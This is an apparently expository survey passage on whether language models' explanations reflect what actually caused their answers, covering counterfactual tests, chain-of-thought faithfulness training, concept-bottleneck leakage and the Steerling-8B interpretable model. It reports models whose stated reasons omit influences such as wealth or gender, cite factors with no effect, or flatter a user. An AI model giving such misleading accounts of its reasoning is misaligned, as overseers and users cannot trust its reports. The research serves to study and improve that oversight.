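One of their questions describes a rich man checking an oven and a low-income man asking for help with measurements, both at a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. The results for three models were:

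| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mention | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mention | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: effect | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.55 |
| What they signed up for | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had almost no effect on its answers, and never cited their wealth, which had a large effect. The explanations therefore seem to fail both guarantees. GPT-3.5 scored a fairly high 0.72 on this question, although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, because the score is a correlation and can be high even when a major cause is missing.

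When the question included the men's wealth, all three models almost always declined to choose, and the GPT models gave the question's ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the wealth information, the GPT models often chose the man who asked for help, even though the question was no less ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models cautious about social identity, and that the models' explanations hide this.

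On 30 questions about social bias, the scores were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, with wide margins of error. On 30 questions from medical exams, the scores were lower, at 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.34 for GPT-4o. One medical question was about a patient who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it.

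The method can misjudge causes that work only in combination, because it changes one concept at a time. For instance, an explanation that cited the rejected applicant's savings would seem to give a false reason. Matton and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with correlated concepts and suggest changing several concepts at once.

### Longer explanations mention more

A model can do well on tests of omission just by mentioning everything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, studied this with 62 models, half of them trained to follow instructions. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, then recorded whether the answer changed and whether the explanation contained the new word. An earlier test scored only how often explanations mentioned words that had changed the answer, so a model that copied out the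 whole question would get a perfect score.

Siegel and colleagues therefore measure the correlation between whether an explanation mentions a word and whether that word changed the answer. Copying the whole question into the explanation no longer raises the score, because the explanation then mentions influential and uninfluential words equally often. The researchers also report the two error rates separately. Failing to mention an influential word counts against completeness. Mentioning a word that didn't change the answer counts, roughly, against the basic guarantee, although the word might still have shifted the probabilities.

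Larger models scored better. Instruction training had no consistent benefit, raising the correlation on one dataset and lowering it on another. Differences in the length of the explanations accounted for much of this. Longer explanations mentioned more of the influential words but also more of those with little influence, so an apparent gain in faithfulness often meant fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

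### Explanations that predict behaviour

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which judges explanations by how well they help an observer predict a model's behaviour, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

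gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 30% of the possible improvement (0.09/0.30). The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which also used human predictors, reached a positive conclusion too.

However, between about 6% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it swerved into the men. The paper describes its measure as an average, which may not give enough assurance where safety requires a worst-case guarantee.

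In 2026 several groups trained models to give explanations that pass such tests. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a chain of thought if it lets a second model predict how the answer would change. If the chain of thought fails, the model rewrites it to state what influenced the answer, then learns from the rewritten version. The training is meant to make the model report its reliance on a hint, not to stop it relying on one. After training, a model that had excused someone for eating their husband's last doughnut wrote that the act was inconsiderate, but added, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective."

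On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, training raised from 12% to 87% the share of influential hints that a monitor could detect. The monitor wrongly reported an influence in less than 3% of the other cases. About one influential hint in eight still went undetected, even among the kinds of hint that the training had covered.

The gains were also narrow. A combined score for both kinds of error improved from 34 to 72 for hints in favour of an answer, but only from 53 to 57 for hints against an answer, such as a fake comment marking it as incorrect. For more general changes to a question, predictions improved by about 2 percentage points, on some tasks because the model's answers became more predictable rather than because its reasoning became more informative. Gains from training on hints did not carry over to general changes, or vice versa.

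Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied a wider range of behaviour. Their automated system finds something odd in a model's replies to a real prompt, then edits the prompt to find out what caused it. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. When the system renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

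Models trained on such experiments became better at predicting whether a given edit would change their own behaviour, including with new kinds of prompt and with planted hints. Training them to give open-ended explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because their confident, specific claims were often wrong. The result for open-ended explanations is more relevant to certification, since someone who reads an explanation usually doesn't know which edit to ask about.

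It is unclear whether models have any special knowledge of what causes their answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a model's own explanations gave a gain 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage when they trained one model on data about a second model. The first model predicted the second's behaviour as well as the second did. The two tests differ, since one compares explanations and the other compares predictions after training. If models have no special access to the causes of their answers, a model's account of its reasons is an informed guess that an outside observer could also make.

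Training can also change the behaviour that the explanations describe. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trains a model on facts about how its original version responds to hints, then tests whether its explanations fit the original version or the trained one. According to the paper's title, the explanations track the change in behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model's general descriptions of its behaviour, such as which requests it refuses, match what it does. Neither method guarantees this agreement for inputs outside the training data.

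### Influences nobody thought to test

An auditor can list every entry on the bank's form, but not everything in a text that might affect a language model. The wording, the order of the facts, the tone and combinations of these could all matter. So a test for omissions covers only the influences that someone suspected and knew how to change.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) partly automates the choice of which biases to test for. A language model proposes concepts that might affect decisions on hiring, loans or university admissions. The system then looks for concepts that change the decisions without appearing as a justification in the chains of thought. Across seven models, it found known biases about gender, race and religion, as well as some that researchers had not reported before, such as one based on the formality of an applicant's writing. A test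 for only race and gender bias would have missed that one, and the automated search is similarly limited to the concepts that the language model proposes.

Basic certification is difficult even though each explanation states a limited number of reasons, because a reason such as "her finances look unstable" doesn't correspond to one entry that an auditor can change. Rewriting the form to make her finances look stable may also change other things, and if the decision stays the same, the reason might still have mattered in combination with another. Because the model's replies vary, the auditor also has to run each version many times, and no finite number of runs can rule out a very small effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. It also notes that asking for an explanation can make a model's answers less accurate, so a model may decide differently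 when it is asked for reasons.

Random sampling could still put an upper bound on how often explanations fail, using the 3/n rule, if an auditor could recognise every failure. An auditor cannot recognise every omission without a full list of the influences on the answer. For false reasons, sampling would at best bound the error rate for one kind of prompt, and tests so far have found many errors.

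A bank could narrow the question by putting its sixteen possible applications into the same fixed template and running the language model on each one many times. This would give good statistical evidence about which entries affect the decision, but only for that template. The list of causes would come from these experiments and would be just as reliable if the model had given no explanation.

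## Models built so that the explanation produces the output

The bank could have a language model read an applicant's letter and fill in the four entries on the form. The bank's formula would then decide from those entries alone, so the entries would both determine the decision and explain it, and the bank would not have to ask the model for reasons afterward.

### Nothing may bypass the explanation

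Write x for the input, e for the explanation and y for the output. The design has two steps:

e = h(x)
y = g(e).

Every path from x to y in the computation must pass through e. If we hold e fixed, no change to the letter, or to any unit in the network that computes h, can change y. The explanation therefore contains every direct cause of the output. This guarantees completeness for the last step on every input, without testing.

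The basic guarantee does not follow, because g may ignore part of e, as the bank's formula ignores marital status. Someone still has to find the causes within g, but that is much easier if g is short. CausEx, for example, could list every cause for small networks with up to 28 yes-or-no inputs.

An explanation that copies out the whole letter also meets the condition, as does the single word "reject", but both are useless. Neither guarantee extends to h. If the language model enters "low income" because of the applicant's surname, the entries correctly explain what the formula did but omit the surname, which caused the rejection.

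### Programs that a solver runs

In 2023 Qing Lyu and colleagues introduced Faithful Chain-of-Thought, in which a language model translates a question into a program and a solver computes the answer from it. *Logic-LM* (2023) has the same design. A language model writes the problem in a symbolic language, a deterministic solver derives the answer, and either fixed rules or a language model put the answer back into words. (With a language model in the last step, the final wording no longer depends on the solver alone.)

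According to *Logic-LM*, this design guarantees faithful reasoning if the model translates the problem correctly. Causal faithfulness doesn't require a correct translation. If the program leaves out a condition in the question, the solver's answer may be wrong, but the program still produced it. A reader can see the mistake in the program, which is harder with an ordinary chain of thought that the model may not have used.

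The program does not explain why the model wrote it. Suppose a hint leads a model to favour answer A, and the model writes a program whose rules lead to A. The program causes the answer, but the hint appears nowhere in it. In the extreme case, the model computes an answer internally and writes a program that only prints it.

Recent systems add steps that make this harder to trace. In *SymbolLKG* (2026), a language model writes code for a solver and uses any error messages to revise it until the code runs or time runs out. The paper describes the output as a rigorous formal proof or a logically valid assignment. That is true of the code that finally ran, but the proof doesn't show that the code matches the question. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) relaxes the logical constraints to cope with errors that language models can make in translation. It can also turn the formal reasoning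 into a short explanation in ordinary language. A user who reads only that explanation is again relying on a description of the reasoning that produced the answer.

For repeated decisions, a bank can close part of this gap by having the language model write the program once, before anyone applies. Nothing about a particular applicant can then influence the program, and the bank can inspect it before using it for everyone. This works for a form with fixed entries but not for letters, because something still has to turn each letter into entries.

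### Concept bottlenecks

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard form of a concept bottleneck model, which uses two neural networks. The first, the encoder, scores the input on a set of named concepts, such as the grade of a tumour. The second, the head, predicts the label from those scores. A doctor who disagrees with a score can correct it and see how the prediction changes.

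Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed three ways to train such a model in 2020:

- *Independent*: the encoder learns the concepts from labelled examples, and the head learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- *Sequential*: the encoder learns first, and the head then learns from the encoder's scores.
- *Joint*: both learn together, by minimising λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the label).

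Joint training can lead the encoder to put extra information into the scores, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a bank's encoder scores "high income" at 0.95 for a married high earner and 0.75 for a single one, and the head approves anyone above 0.85. Both scores round to "high income", so the encoder looks perfectly accurate, but the head rejects the single applicant. The score causes the rejection and nothing bypasses it, but it also carries marital status, which its name doesn't indicate.

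Parisini and colleagues demonstrate it with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is true when either concept is. With λ = 1, the scores for the first concept also varied with the second concept and with the label. With λ = 0.01, they resembled the label more than the first concept. In a medical example, a model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If no concept records this, training can encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

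Checking the accuracy of the concepts is not enough to detect leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that predicts whether someone is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

### Measuring and reducing leakage

One way to measure leakage compares how much a predicted concept ĉᵢ reveals about the label y with how much the true concept cᵢ does. A concept leaks if

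I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y),

where I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity tells us nothing about the other. Parisini and colleagues also measure *interconcept leakage*, the extra information that predicted concepts carry about each other. They report that the two scores strongly predict how a model behaves when people correct its concepts.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both scores to four designs, training each once:

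| Design | Leakage about the label | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embeddings (a vector for each concept) | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The model in the last row has the best leakage score only because it predicts the label directly from the image rather than through its concepts, so the concepts don't need to carry extra information. A low leakage score is therefore evidence for a guarantee only if the model also meets the condition on paths.

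The scores are also estimates. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes a related measure, tests it mainly on synthetic data, and finds that its stability depends on the classifier used to detect the extra information. A classifier may find no extra information because it is too weak, and averages over single concepts can miss information that is split between two of them.

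Interventions give a more direct test. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the predicted concepts with their true values. If the head uses what the concepts mean, its accuracy should not fall. A second test retrains the model with shuffled concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance (10% on CIFAR-10). The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage in either test. This is good evidence, though a test of average accuracy could miss leakage in only a few cases.

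The most reliable remedy is to train the two parts independently and round each concept to yes or no. In the example above, both high earners would then get the same entry and the same decision. Parisini and colleagues say that such *hard* models cannot leak, by definition. The encoder is trained without the label, and the head receives only the rounded values. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls the rounding an ad hoc version of a more general remedy, the information bottleneck, which favours scores that contain all the information about a concept and nothing else.

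Even a hard model can infer a concept from the wrong evidence. An encoder that learned to recognise high incomes might rely partly on postcode, because the two are correlated. Changing the postcode could then change the income entry and therefore the decision, and a report on the concepts would not show this.

Removing leakage can also reduce accuracy if the listed concepts leave out information the task needs. Some designs deliberately give the head other information about the input through a bypass. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting the head of such a model to the concepts can make its predictions substantially worse. When people know which concepts are missing, such as whether a cancer has spread, adding them seems the better solution.

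### Networks that output their own reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a network to return a prediction together with a set S of input features that is supposed to be enough for it. This is the same idea as an abductive explanation, except that the network produces the set in one pass without a solver. During training, the network runs a second time on an input that keeps the features in S and changes the rest. The training objective is

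prediction error + λ × (disagreement between the two runs) + ξ × (size of S).

The changed features can take a fixed value, random values or the worst values that an attack can find nearby. With attacks, the results for images were:

| Dataset | Share of the image in S | S was sufficient | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1.4% | 99.3% of cases | +0.15 points |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96 points |
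| ImageNet (photographs) | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7 points |

The method takes a tiny fraction of a second per explanation, while some rival methods take minutes. On two language tasks, the sets were sufficient in 95% to 98% of cases, but they were large, containing 29% to 54% of the text.

These networks do not meet the condition on paths. The prediction comes from the first run, which reads the whole input, and the explanation is a second output computed from the same hidden layers. Whether S is sufficient therefore depends on how well the training worked, and on ImageNet S was insufficient in about a fifth of cases. The true failure rates may be higher, because an attack can miss a counterexample that a verifier would find. The small sets for digits are less informative than they look, because the attack changed each pixel by at most 0.12. If training has made the network robust to such small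 changes, almost any set of pixels will pass the test.

Returning the prediction from the second run instead would make the explanation produce the output. With a fixed value for the hidden pixels, this would have changed the answer for only about 3.5% of digits. The pixels outside S would have no direct effect on the output, but they could still influence which pixels the network selects. The pattern of hidden pixels can also carry a signal, as with the earlier mask that made a bird look like a frog.

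### A language model with named concepts

The most ambitious attempt so far comes from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, present Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters that learned from 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). It is a diffusion model, meaning that it learns to fill in hidden tokens rather than to predict the next one. They set five requirements for an explanation:

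- *Nativeness*: the variables it names are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a stated tolerance.
- *Validity*: the model's training included interventions of that kind.
- *Interpretation*: each variable's description matches what the variable encodes.
- *Coverage*: the variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

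The first two together come close to the basic guarantee. Coverage is a weaker version of the complete one.

To meet these requirements, the model splits its last hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

Here k combines 33,732 named concepts, u combines about three times as many unnamed ones, and ε is the residual. Because the output layer is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε, and the contributions from k and u are each sums over individual concepts.

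The sum is exact for any choice of k and u, because the residual is defined as h − k − u. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows the same operations in its diagram of the model, which removes the concept information from the hidden state and then adds it back. By these equations, the output layer receives the original h, as it would without the concepts. Changing a concept affects the output only if the residual stays at its old value. The residual is therefore the kind of bypass that the condition on paths rules out.

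Madsen and colleagues discourage the model from relying on this bypass by randomly dropping the residual during training. They considered removing it altogether but kept it because the loss of capability was too large. They then measure how much of a prediction comes from the concepts:

concept contribution = (|k's part| + |u's part|) / (|k's part| + |u's part| + |ε's part|).

This measure reached 89% after instruction training, but it includes unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of a prediction a person could read. It also ignores cancellation. If the three parts contribute 5, −5 and 1 to a token's score, the measure is 91%, even though the first two cancel and leave only the residual's contribution of 1.

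### Do the names fit?

Human raters compared names for 34 of the concepts with the words most typical of the text labelled with each concept. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave the automatically generated names an average of 3.98 and names written by other people 3.50. These ratings support the quality of the names but don't test what the model's own variables encode. To test this, a language model judged whether each concept's direction favours tokens that fit its name, and the final model scored an average of 3.81 out of 5.

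A variable could do well on this test and still leak, meaning that it carries information about the output beyond the concept it is named for. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. To prevent leakage, they fed the true concept labels forward for part of the training, but by the end the model used only its own predictions. None of their four interpretability metrics measures leakage.

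Tests of interventions have had mixed results. When Madsen and colleagues pushed the model towards a randomly chosen concept, the text scored 1.25 out of 2 for expressing it, compared with 0.03 for an earlier version without any push. The writing scored only 1.06 out of 2 for quality. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to correct the model's mistakes in recognising medical emergencies. They selected the 20 concepts most associated with each type of emergency. Setting these to zero corrected 17 of 85 missed emergencies but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong. Setting them to the high end of their values in correctly detected emergencies corrected 19 and made 24 wrong. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and made 29 wrong, so the choice of concepts made no clear difference.

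Basu and colleagues' result suggests that someone who knows the names of the relevant concepts may still be unable to predict how changing them will affect an answer. It doesn't refute the sums for single tokens, because they judged whole replies, in which each new token affects later ones, and chose concepts by correlation rather than by contribution.

The model's attributions to the input and to the training data guarantee less. Input attribution is required to measure how much a token's score changes when a word is hidden, but the model uses integrated gradients with a hidden word as the baseline. Integrated gradients can give a score of zero to an input that affects the output, as in the example of the smaller of two numbers. Training makes a hidden word a natural baseline, but the method also uses mixtures of hidden and visible words that did not occur in training. For the training data,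 the system retrieves passages similar to the output, and Madsen and colleagues state that similarity is not causation.

### What it costs, and who would use it

The argument for building models this way is that explanation methods applied after training look for a structure that ordinary training does not optimize for. Madsen and colleagues add that retraining an ordinary model can change its internal variables completely, while a fixed list of concepts gives every version the same vocabulary. This makes versions easier to compare, though they may still use different concepts for the same decision.

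The evidence on whether adding the concepts reduces performance is incomplete. In experiments across a thousandfold range of computing power, any performance loss from adding them did not seem to grow with scale. At full size, the only comparison is with other developers' models. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the concepts probably don't explain the whole gap. The gap was wider after instruction training, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks and three of the five models in that comparison scored above 50%.

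The strongest current models are not built this way, so a guarantee for Steerling-8B does not apply to them. Madsen and colleagues think their results make an interpretable frontier model feasible, but nobody has built one. Even in such a model, the network that computes the concepts would remain unexplained. They say their guarantee covers only specific questions about the output and does not account for every neuron.

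The reply is weaker against programs and solvers, because the strongest available model can write the program. It also matters less for decisions like the bank's, which do not need a frontier model. A bank that applies a fixed formula to entries that applicants supply and can correct has no encoder to explain. If the bank also accepts letters, it can show applicants the entries that the language model extracted from their letters and let them dispute any errors before the formula runs.
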